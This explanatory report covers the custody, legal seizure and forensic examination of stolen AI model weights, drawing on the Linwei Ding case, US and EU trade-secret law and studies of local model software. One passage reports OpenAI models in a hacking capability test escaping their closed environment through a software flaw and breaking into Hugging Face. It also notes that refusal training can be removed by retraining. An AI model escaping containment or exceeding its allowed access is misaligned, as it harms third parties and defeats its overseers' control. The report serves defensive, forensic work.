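# Handling and examining stolen or seized AI model weights

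## What stolen model weights are and who may end up holding them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, measures how far off its prediction of the next word is, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. The model's abilities, from writing programs to breaking into computers, depend on the resulting weights. The weights are in ordinary files, so anyone who copies the files has the model.

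Security specialists have written a lot about preventing the theft of model weights but very little about what to do with a stolen copy once it is found. The best-known study of prevention, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), mentions planning for the harm that follows a theft but does not examine it. A copy could turn up on a suspect's hard drive, on a rented server or in a captured data centre, and somebody would then have to decide who keeps it, how to preserve it as evidence, whether to run it and when to delete it. As of early December 2026, no police force, court or company had publicly described doing this with a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. The procedure therefore has to be drawn from related cases, each of which tests some part of it.

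### What is in a checkpoint

Developers save a model as a checkpoint, a set of files that records the weights at one moment. The weight files make up nearly all of its size. A small settings file describes the architecture, including how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. The tokenizer is a table used to convert text into the numbered word fragments (tokens) that the model processes, and to convert its output back into text. A checkpoint meant for resuming training may also contain the optimiser's state, which includes running averages for every weight and can make the checkpoint several times larger. Public releases normally omit this state, so finding it gives an investigator some reason to suspect that the files came from inside a developer's training system.

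A model with one trillion weights, or parameters, takes up about 2 terabytes if each weight occupies 16 bits, and about 1 terabyte at 8 bits. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a wallet, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in about four and a half hours. RAND counts the size as an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, which is reasonable inside a data centre that watches its outgoing traffic.

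Going from 16 bits to 8 is an example of quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a coarser scale. The model usually loses a little accuracy and becomes much cheaper to run, so a thief has a practical reason to do it. Quantisation also makes the simplest test for matching two copies of a model less useful. Investigators routinely compute a hash, a short value that changes if any bit of a file changes, for every file they take. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, for all practical purposes, but different hashes are little evidence that the models differ, since quantisation changes all the hashes, and so does dividing the same weights among files of a different size.

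To use the copy, a holder needs computing power and the model's architecture, according to RAND, which adds that the holder might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The shape of each block of numbers reveals a good part of the design. Computing power is the more serious obstacle, but still a modest one. Eight of Nvidia's H200 processors, a common server configuration, have 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory between them, just enough to hold a trillion weights at 8 bits each. A holder without such a machine can rent one, or run the model very slowly from ordinary memory. Weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though these figures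 are for old models.

The developer also cannot supervise how the copy is used. A company that serves a model from its own computers can log requests, filter answers and close accounts, but these controls are not part of the weight files. The copy still tends to refuse dangerous requests, because training put that tendency into the weights, but a holder can weaken or remove it with a little more training.

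### Theft and distillation

Many public complaints about stolen AI concern distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, rather than the theft of weights. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes distillation as a common training method, which laboratories also use on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA made a similar charge against six China-based firms and named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn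 of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

Even if all of this is true, the accused firms may never have held Claude's or GPT's weights, because distillation copies a model's behaviour. The new model has its own weights and often a different architecture, so an examiner who compares it with the original weight by weight should expect no match, and there is no copied file to return. The evidence is in account records and in similarities between the models' answers. Some of it may be unobtainable. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a competitor can also buy conversations with a model from third parties, which is harder to stop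 than direct extraction.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is also different from weight theft. A letter from the Office of Representative Latta mentions reports that outsiders reached Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, through a vendor's systems, and classes the incident as "not model-weight theft". The distinction matters because Anthropic can end such access by closing the account or cutting off the vendor, but nobody can remotely disable a copy of the weights.

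### Who may hold a stolen copy

The model's owner is the obvious holder and the best equipped, since it has the hardware, the staff and the original weights. It may find its model on a stranger's server and download the files as proof, or the police may return the stolen files to it.

Police are more likely to find stolen weights by accident, on a computer they seized for another reason. Once a case goes to trial, the material passes to prosecutors, the court and experts for both sides. This happened with AI trade secrets, though not weights, in the US prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. A cloud host may hold a copy without knowing it because a thief rented space there, and its automatic backups may have made several more. An intelligence service may take a copy in an operation abroad and have good reasons to keep it secret. A stranger may also send a link to an academic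 or journalist, who makes another copy by clicking on it. This person probably has no secure room, no legal authority and no clear idea whom to call.

Much of the examination depends on whether the model's owner will help. A cooperating owner can supply its original weights as a reference copy. The examiner first compares the hashes of the two copies. If they differ, the examiner can line up the two sets of weights and subtract one from the other. A quantised copy shows small rounding differences almost everywhere, while further training leaves larger differences, often concentrated in certain layers. The owner also knows what the model could do in safety tests, which helps the examiner decide how careful to be before running it.

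The authorities have none of this when they capture a model from an owner who refuses to help, such as a criminal group that trained its own system or a laboratory in a hostile state. The examiner has to work out the architecture and the tokenizer if those files are missing, and test the model to find out what it can do. The examiner also has no clean original to compare it with when looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A cooperating owner complicates the examination in a different way, because it is the victim but may also be embarrassed by the theft, and it has a commercial interest in what the examiner learns about its product and in what the public hears.

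### How exposed the weights are

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, although many cases of distillation have been reported (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters, about 1 October 2026). The story covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked each company for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to its weights, and for an account of its defences. Senator Banks had sent nine letters with related questions in April, including whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government when they detected a threat (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The letters suggest that the government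 could count on little voluntary reporting from the companies.

Few older cases are on record either. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

A newer case, which became public in November 2026, involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. It suffered two break-ins in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated group carried out the first, and that on 24 October intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig mentions "datasets and other AI-related data", while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* on the Chinese technology site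 DoNews, lists unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers among the data that the intruders reached. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, also mentions partially created models. These accounts probably all rely on the company's own notice and investigation, so they amount to one piece of evidence. They do not establish that the intruders kept usable copies, and nothing in them indicates that a frontier model was involved or that a copy was recovered.

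The weights belonged to customers, and the intrusion happened at their supplier's supplier. DoNews reports that the attackers wanted to steal access credentials to resell, which would make the weights incidental. Police who arrest such a group could find model files that neither they nor the thieves were looking for. News of a breach can also be slow to reach customers. Notion, which used Fireworks to run open-weight models, learned on 6 November, thirteen days after the second intrusion, that the attackers might have reached its customers' data.

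The usual measure of security at frontier laboratories is a five-level scale that RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Higher levels require defences that can stop more capable attackers, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, takes this to mean that their defences can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers but may fail against a sophisticated operation backed by a state such as China.

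There is little public evidence for the rating. Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, attributed it to two people familiar with the matter and could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither is fully at level 3. *After Mythos*, a memo she wrote with Covino earlier in the year, made much the same case but took a harsher view of defences against criminals, judging most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal actors alike. The best support comes from Anthropic, which has no motive to understate its own security. In a risk report in August, it acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had yet reached the required level.

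There may have been more thefts than the few that are known, because defences that a state can get past may well fail to detect the intrusion. Companies are also unlikely to strengthen their defences enough to stop states soon, since the remedies Rosen lists (cutting systems off from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers, fewer employees with access) would slow down their own work.

### The stages of handling and their dangers

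Handling a found copy involves six stages. The holder first secures it by cutting off the machine's network access and controlling who can get to it. The holder then records hashes of the files and keeps a chain of custody, a log of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. Without that log, a court may refuse to rely on the evidence. Third, the holder reports the find to the owner, the police or a government agency, and often should do so before the recording is complete. Fourth, the holder identifies the model. Many model files on a seized computer will be open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, and RAND observes that securing a particular copy of these serves no purpose. If the copy does matter, an examiner studies it, beginning with static examination, which is reading the files and numbers without running the model. The examiner may go further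 with an offline run, in which the model takes in and produces text on an isolated machine without tools, or a tool-connected run, in which it can execute code or act on other systems. Finally, the holder returns or destroys the copy, along with every duplicate made during the process.

Copies made during an investigation are the first danger. Good practice requires a forensic image, an exact copy of the storage device, so that nobody needs to touch the original again. Investigators then make a backup and a copy for the defence's expert, and perhaps upload the weights to a rented server because the police have no machine large enough to run the model. Such copying is harmless with most evidence, but each copy of the weights is the complete stolen article, which somebody has to guard and later account for.

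Opening the files may also compromise the computer. Some model file formats can carry code that runs on loading, and a thief who expects an investigation can add malicious code. A related attack on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, succeeded in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* explains that a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the site's processing software to run code on its servers, which gave access to its internal systems.

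Finally, the model may do harm when it runs. The attacker in the Hugging Face case was a group of OpenAI's own models undergoing a test of their hacking ability. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models were in a closed test environment with their safeguards lowered. They found a flaw in another company's software, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them in the test. OpenAI had built those models and was running them on purpose. An examiner would know far less about a captured model whose training was unknown. Running the model offline removes most of the means for that kind of escape, but the text it produces could still be a working recipe for a weapon, so the examiner has to secure that text too.

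## Court custody of stolen AI secrets: the Linwei Ding case and the US seizure statute

The closest public precedent for a court handling stolen frontier weights is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied confidential files about Google's AI data centres, though none of the files were weights. Ding worked on the software that runs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most AI models use, and his job gave him legitimate access to the files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), they were mostly design documents and specifications. They covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU machines, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

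### The theft and the investigation

From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding pasted material from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged file transfers out of its network but did not discover these uploads until the end of 2023. In the meantime, a Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he appeared to be at work.

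Google first noticed a smaller batch of files, which Ding uploaded from China to a second account on 2 December 2023. When a Google investigator questioned him six days later, he said he had wanted a record of his own work. He then signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything. More than 1,000 files were still in the first account. He resigned on 26 December. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, and so after signing the statement.

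On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and seized his electronic devices. A week later it used a second warrant to obtain the contents of both cloud accounts.

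The known size of the theft grew during the case. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 files and charged four counts of theft, while the 2025 version mentioned more than 1,000 files and charged fourteen counts. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's final total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

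On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The charges covered uploads Ding made in 2022 and 2023, but the prosecutors' evidence that he planned to work with the Chinese state came from later in 2023. The judge said this evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

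Courthouse News reports that at an earlier hearing, Chhabria asked whether the December download was a new crime or part of the old one. He told prosecutors that they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. The same question would often come up with stolen weights, because a thief is likely to move the files between machines and make new copies. Prosecutors who want to rely on a later copy should charge it separately.

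On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

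### If the files had been weights

A 2-terabyte checkpoint is too large to paste into Apple Notes. A bulk transfer would be easier to notice, although Google's logs were of little use until somebody looked at them. An engineer with access to a data centre might also copy the files directly to a rented server without using a laptop. A search of the engineer's home might then find only login details.

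The delay would also have done more harm if Ding had taken model weights. Twenty-nine days passed between Google's interview with him and the FBI's search, long enough to copy a 2-terabyte checkpoint more than 150 times at one gigabit per second. Ding's case shows that a signed promise to delete files offers little protection. An owner that suspects an employee of taking weights should therefore go to the police on the first day and ask them to preserve the employee's accounts.

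If the stolen files were model weights, the absence of any sign of use would also be less reassuring than it was with Ding's documents. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Building a supercomputer from them would have taken engineers, chips and a lot of money, whereas a thief could run stolen weights the same day without the owner's knowledge.

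Some of the proof would be easier in a case about stolen weights. Ding's jury had to consider over 100 technical documents, and the defence disputed that they were trade secrets. Federal law protects information as a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A developer could establish most of this for unpublished weights with its access records and training costs. However, jurors could not read the weights and would depend on experts to tell them whose model it was. The defence could more easily dispute the experts' answer if the thief had quantised or retrained the model.

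### Seizing a copy without warning the holder

The FBI used criminal warrants against Ding. An owner can also act without waiting for prosecutors, through a civil procedure that Congress created in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(2), a federal judge can order the seizure of stolen material before the holder knows of the lawsuit. The main guide to the procedure is Lau's *Trade Secret Seizure Best Practices* (2017), which the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, published for judges. Owners seldom requested these orders in the law's first ten years, and judges rarely granted them, according to *DTSA Data Shows Hidden Value Of Ex Parte Seizure Filings* (Pulido, Mitchell and Rieder, 2026).

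#### The conditions for an order

A judge may grant the order only in extraordinary circumstances. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the owner must show that the holder would evade an ordinary injunction and that the owner faces immediate and irreparable injury. The owner must also show that the holder probably obtained the secret by improper means, or conspired to, and has the material in their "actual possession". The owner must not have publicised the planned seizure.

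Stolen weights easily meet the injury condition, because no court can recall the copies that a holder makes. The actual possession condition is much harder to meet. Congress included it to protect third parties, such as the server operator in a Senate report that Lau quotes. If a thief stores a secret on someone else's server, the order does not cover the server or its data. A model that needs eight data-centre processors will often be on rented machines, so a marshal could take the drive in the thief's desk but would have to leave the running copy. To reach it, the owner would need the hosting company's help or a criminal warrant, as the FBI did for Ding's cloud accounts.

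#### Who carries it out

A federal officer, normally a US marshal, carries out the seizure, and the owner and its agents may not take part. This rule ended an older practice in which the owner's lawyer seized the goods and kept them in the lawyer's office. Most marshals would not recognise a stolen trade secret, so the judge may appoint a technical expert who has no ties to the owner and has signed a confidentiality agreement. The owner nominates and pays this expert but may not direct the work. Lau recommends that the owner disclose any financial relationship with the expert in the previous two years.

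An expert who handles weights should ideally be neutral, since they may see the holder's other files, but few qualified people are. Most engineers who have experience with trillion-parameter models work for the owner or for a competitor that would want to see the weights. A university researcher or government laboratory specialist would be a safer choice.

Lau recommends that the expert finish on site within eight hours. Reading 2 terabytes from an ordinary hard drive takes about three hours, which leaves time to compute hashes and compare them with the owner's list. To help identify an altered copy, the owner could supply a small sample of weights from each layer, so the expert wouldn't need to bring a complete reference copy. Lau expects the owner to provide such search tools at a briefing before the seizure.

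#### The ban on copying

The judge must prohibit any copying of the seized property until the parties have had a hearing. Lau thinks this may rule out forensic imaging, in which case the officers would have to take the device itself.

The ban helps limit the number of copies, but it leaves the court with only one, so a disk failure could destroy the evidence. If the weights are spread over several disks in a server, the officers may have to remove a machine that weighs more than 100 kilograms. The statute also calls for the narrowest possible seizure and minimal disruption to legitimate business, so a company that uses the same server for lawful work would have good grounds to object.

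#### Storage and the network ban

The court takes custody of whatever the officers seize but may have nowhere suitable to keep it. Lau therefore recommends appointing a storage company, which the owner again nominates and pays. The owner should submit a chart comparing its own security with the company's, and justify any shortfall in the company's. This is a sensible test for weights, and an unplugged drive in a vault is easier to guard than a model that serves customers. But a storage company that only matched a developer at level 3 of RAND's scale might not keep out the state intelligence services that would most want the drive.

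Until the hearing, nobody may connect a seized storage device to a network or the internet without both parties' consent. Lau suggests keeping electronic devices in Faraday enclosures (bags, boxes or cages that block radio signals). The expert may leave a device switched on inside one if turning it off would lock the data behind encryption. This works for a phone, but a server with eight AI processors can draw around ten kilowatts and cannot run in a bag. The expert would have to unplug its network cables and leave it under guard, or shut it down and risk losing access to the data.

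Read literally, the network ban also prevents the expert from running the largest models, which run on a cluster (a group of machines joined by a network), even if the cluster has no outside connection. Running a model of any size copies its weights into the processors' memory, which arguably breaks the ban on copying. An expert should therefore not run the model before the hearing.

Lau's sample order for storage companies prohibits them from searching or copying the material without the court's approval. It also has a blank line for extra security measures, where the judge could require that weights be encrypted and that the court keep the key.

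#### The hearing

The seizure and the hearing must both take place within seven days of the order. A week is enough to show that two sets of hashes match, but probably too short to settle a dispute over a retrained model. The statutory bans on copying and network connections last only until the hearing, so the judge should renew them in a new order for as long as the court holds the weights. The judge may also appoint a special master, a neutral person who examines the seized material for the court. The special master would be a natural choice to compare the seized weights with the owner's reference copy.

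### Letting the defence test the evidence

A defendant may deny that the seized files are the owner's model, and a fair trial requires letting a defence expert check. To test the claimed match, the expert needs both the seized files and the owner's reference copy. If the thief had only a quantised version, the trial could expose a better copy than the one the thief had. The evidence may also have to be kept for years. The FBI seized Ding's devices in January 2024, and his appeal was still pending in October 2026. Lau asks for a storage company that can keep seized material for at least three months.

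US courts have two established ways to give the defence access to sensitive evidence. In disputes over software, judges usually issue a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. A typical order puts the source code on a computer without an internet connection, in a locked room at the office of the owner's lawyers. The other side's expert reads it there and may take away a limited number of printed pages. For other confidential documents, the order often lets the opposing lawyers and outside experts have copies but forbids them to show the documents to their client.

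The rules for child abuse images are stricter. Section 3509(m) of title 18 keeps the images in the custody of the government or the court during a criminal case. The judge must refuse to give the defence a copy so long as the defendant, the defence lawyers and their experts have ample opportunity to examine the material at a government facility.

A protective order that gives the defence its own copy is better for the defendant. The expert can use familiar tools, work at any hour and test ideas without the prosecution learning of them. Printed excerpts could not replace the copy, because a trillion weights at 3,000 to a page would fill more than 300 million pages, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them. However, a court can punish an expert for a leak but cannot get the weights back. A leaked frontier model could help strangers break into computers or build weapons, whereas a leak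 of source code mainly hurts its owner.

Keeping the weights in official custody avoids that extra copy but makes the defence's work harder. The defence's expert has to work in a building that the prosecution may control. If the machine logs every question the expert asks the model, prosecutors could read the log and work out the defence's argument. The right to inspect a trillion-parameter model is also little use unless the government supplies a computer that can run it, and a defendant without much money could not rent one even if the court allowed it.

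For frontier weights, official custody is the better starting point because a leak is irreversible, while the harm custody does to the defence can be reduced. The court should hold the weights and use technical staff who do not report to the prosecution. The defence should get as much computing time as the prosecution and be allowed to use its own software and keep its logs private. Much of the dispute may not require a full copy. Under an ordinary protective order, the defence expert could receive hashes, lists of files and measurements of how far each layer differs from the reference copy.

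Section 3509(m) does not apply to weights, so a judge would have to rely on the general power in federal criminal procedure to restrict the disclosure of evidence for good cause. The defence could reply that Congress limited the exception in section 3509(m) to one kind of material. That argument would be strong if the model were old or only modestly capable, and an ordinary protective order should then be enough.

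### What a finder risks by keeping a copy

Section 1832 of title 18, under which Ding was convicted of theft, also covers people who receive, buy or possess a stolen trade secret. According to the charges in the US Department of Justice's 2025 indictment, possession is a crime only if the person knows the secret is stolen and has no authorisation to hold it. The person must also intend to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and know or intend that this will injure the owner. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison for each count.

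Someone who finds a checkpoint on a second-hand server and calls the police does not intend to profit or to injure the owner. A start-up that knowingly builds a product on stolen weights probably meets every condition. The law is less clear for a researcher who keeps a stolen copy for a safety study. Prosecutors would have to argue that a publication or a grant counts as an economic benefit. That argument seems weak, but few researchers would want to test it in court. The section also covers unauthorised copying, so even moving the files to a safer drive is worth discussing with a lawyer first.

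A civil lawsuit is the greater risk for a researcher. The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who acquires it with reason to know that someone obtained it improperly, and the owner does not have to prove any plan to profit. Section 1833(b) protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected crime, but it gives them no right to keep a copy afterwards. Weights that have already spread across the public internet may no longer count as a secret, but a finder can rarely judge whether they do.

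### Taking a copy abroad

Ding had booked a flight to Beijing and could have carried a drive of model weights in his luggage. Lau notes that a customs officer may be better placed than a marshal to seize material crossing a border.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models (those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations). In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. That left no enforced US export rule aimed specifically at weights, though other controls remained, including limits on exports to companies on the department's restricted list. An investigator who wants to send a seized copy to a foreign laboratory in late 2026 should ask the department first, since it could have issued a replacement.

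### Seizure under European Union law

The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive requires member states to let their courts order a seizure before trial, but it is less suited to a bare copy of the weights. The provision covers suspected infringing goods, which the directive defines as goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret in their design, production or marketing. A commercial chatbot built on stolen weights fits that definition reasonably well, but a checkpoint on a private drive is the secret itself, so the secret's owner might have to rely on national rules for preserving evidence. The directive also leaves practical matters such as storage and network connections to national law.

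European courts have less freedom than American courts to keep the defendant away from the evidence. In an American civil case, the judge can restrict the evidence to lawyers and outside experts. A European judge may limit access to a small group, but that group must include at least one person from each party as well as the lawyers. If a company in the EU were sued over stolen weights, one of its own people would have a right to see the evidence, and the judge would have to decide whether to give that person supervised access to the model or a copy of it.

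## Finding and preserving weights on a seized computer: the 2026 study of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp

When police seize a computer with a stolen model on it, they need to find out whether anyone ran the model, and for what purpose. Running a model does not change its weights, so they have to look for evidence in the records of the program that ran it. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined the traces left by Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three popular programs that let people run a language model on their own computer without an internet connection. LM Studio and Ollama both use llama.cpp to do the calculations. LM Studio adds a chat window, while Ollama adds a background server that other programs can send prompts to.

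### What the programs left on the disk

Murtuza installed each program on two virtual machines (simulated computers), one with Windows 11 and one with Ubuntu Linux. Comparing full disk copies from before and after showed which files the program had added or changed. Each session used the same ten prompts, some with invented keywords that were easy to search for later. Murtuza also captured the machines' memory during the chats and recorded their network traffic.

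| | Ollama | LM Studio | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | `.ollama/models` in the user's home folder | `.lmstudio/models` in the user's home folder | Wherever the user put them |
| Prompts | `.ollama/history` | `.lmstudio/conversations`, with the answers | The command history of the operating system |
| Settings | System variables or, on Linux, a service file | Preset files inside `.lmstudio` | The command that started the program |
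| Logs | `.ollama/logs/server.log` | `.lmstudio/server-logs`, sorted by month | None found |
| Missing from the saved prompts | Answers, and prompts from other programs | Nothing in the ten-prompt test | Everything typed in interactive mode |

LM Studio left the most evidence. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and answers on both systems, along with the times, the model's name and the settings. Ollama saved every prompt typed at its command line but not the answers. With llama.cpp, if the prompt was part of the command that started the program, the operating system saved it with the user's other commands. If the user started the program first and then typed the prompt, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk. In that case, a copy of the computer's memory may be the only source, and the prompts disappear from memory when the program closes.

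Some less obvious records may matter more in a theft case. LM Studio's server logs include the network addresses of other machines that used the model. LM Studio also keeps a separate history of requests from scripts, which do not appear in the chat window. If a user gave the model documents to read, LM Studio may still have their text after the user deletes the originals. Even after the weights are gone, its folders can show which model was on the computer.

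To find the weights, an examiner can search the whole disk for the letters "GGUF", which mark the start of a file in llama.cpp's format. The first part of the file lists the model's architecture, number of parameters and level of quantisation. A checkpoint straight from a developer would probably be in another format, so the examiner should also list the largest files on the disk.

A thief who wanted to use one of these programs would have to convert such a checkpoint to GGUF, and would probably quantise it at the same time. The computer might then hold both the original and the converted copy, and Ollama makes another copy when a user imports a file. Llama.cpp runs only the architectures its code supports. A thief with a model of secret design would have to add code to support it, and finding that code on the computer would be good evidence that whoever wrote it knew the model was not an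 ordinary download.

### Who ran the model, and why

Prompts are the best evidence of why a defendant kept the weights. It will be hard to claim curiosity if the history contains weeks of questions from paying customers. Such a history could also help prosecutors prove intent to benefit someone other than the owner, which the federal trade secret offence requires.

Proving who typed the prompts is harder. The files are in one user account's folder, but somebody else may have used that account, just as a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China. Investigators would need to match the chat times with other evidence, such as door records, phone locations or personal details in the prompts.

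An empty history is weak evidence that nobody used the model. Murtuza points out that users can delete the chats, turn off the logs or run the program from a USB stick. In Murtuza's view, choosing llama.cpp may suggest technical skill and some awareness of forensic methods. That inference deserves little weight in court, since many engineers use llama.cpp because they like working from the command line.

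The study is a useful guide to examining a laptop or desktop, but it covers only one version of each program and ten prompts. It also assumes that the suspect has not encrypted the disk or shredded files. The paper lists LM Studio 0.3.24 but names installer files for 0.2.22, so there is some doubt about which version Murtuza tested. An examiner should therefore repeat the test with the version on the seized machine.

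A bigger limitation is that Murtuza left out shared servers and cloud systems. A thief with a trillion-parameter model would probably run it on a server, with server software such as vLLM. Investigators would have to work out what that software records, ideally before a case requires it.

### Which evidence disappears first

Forensic examiners normally collect evidence in the order it will disappear, an approach called the order of volatility. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed a nine-level version for AI systems in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The list starts with the memory of the GPUs or similar chips that run the model.

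| | Evidence | What it contains | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory | The calculation in progress | Very low without tools installed beforehand |
| 2 | Context window | The full text the model is processing | Low unless the software logged it |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic | Requests and commands on their way to other systems | Low unless someone was recording |
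| 4 | Main memory | The state of the programs that serve the model | Possible, but current tools handle AI software poorly |
| 5 | Logs | Requests, answers and errors | Good if logging was on |
| 6 | Document stores | Files the model can search for information | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7 | Agent records | Actions the model took with tools, and its saved notes | Good if the software kept them |
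| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | The trained model | Good for whoever holds the files |
| 9 | Training data and history | How the developer made the model | Good for the developer, poor for others |

Weights come eighth because they stay the same while everything ranked above them changes or vanishes. Copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint first would take at least half an hour. In that time, a running model can overwrite its earlier work in memory, and the server may delete old log entries to make room for new ones, which would leave much less evidence of what the thief did with the model.

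Dehghantanha and Homayoun focus on investigations into why an AI system did harm, rather than on theft. Their running example is a financial assistant that starts steering customers towards a fraudulent product. In a theft, the weights are also the stolen property, and an accomplice may be trying to retrieve or erase them. Police should therefore block access to the weights immediately, even though they copy them late.

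The order is part of a wider process model, which divides an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. What investigators can do in each phase depends on their access to the model. With white-box access they have the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. With grey-box access they have only logs, prompts and other records of its use, and with black-box access only its inputs and outputs.

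Police with a seized server would have the weights and the thief's logs but no training data, so their access would fall between white-box and grey-box. They could not trace a strange behaviour to particular training examples without more help from the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend stating a separate confidence level for each finding, which would suit such a case.

Nobody has yet evaluated the workflow across a set of real investigations, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call it a first scaffold, not a validated standard. The upper levels of the list are the least practical. The two researchers describe recovery from accelerator memory as largely aspirational, and police who arrive unannounced will not have installed recording tools on a thief's server, so in practice they would start with main memory.

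### Finding a server that is still running

Suppose police enter a rented unit and find a server with eight AI processors working at full load. If they cut the power, they lose everything in memory, which may include the disk encryption keys, because a server keeps those keys in memory while it is using encrypted disks. If they leave the server on, the model continues whatever it was doing, and someone elsewhere can copy the weights out or delete them.

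The usual American guidance comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of forensic practitioners. Its *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* (draft version 2.0, June 2025) tells officers to look for destructive activity first, and to unplug a desktop computer if it is wiping its files. They should isolate the machine from any network and consider capturing its memory. If a running machine has encrypted disks, or the storage system is large, they should consider asking someone more experienced.

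For a server that is not destroying anything, this suggests disconnecting the network first, then capturing memory, then cutting the power. Disconnecting the network takes some care. If the model is spread over several machines, officers should cut the group's outside connection but keep the links between the machines. Many servers also have a separate port for remote control, which works even when the main system is off. The weights may be on a storage system elsewhere in the building that becomes unreachable when the cable is unplugged. A thief could also have set the server to erase itself if it loses contact, so one officer should stand ready to cut the power.

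A model with tools can still change files on the machine after the network is disconnected. A technician may be able to suspend the program, which stops it running but leaves its memory in place. Suspending it alters the state of the evidence, so the technician needs to record the step, and it would be sensible to test it on a similar server first.

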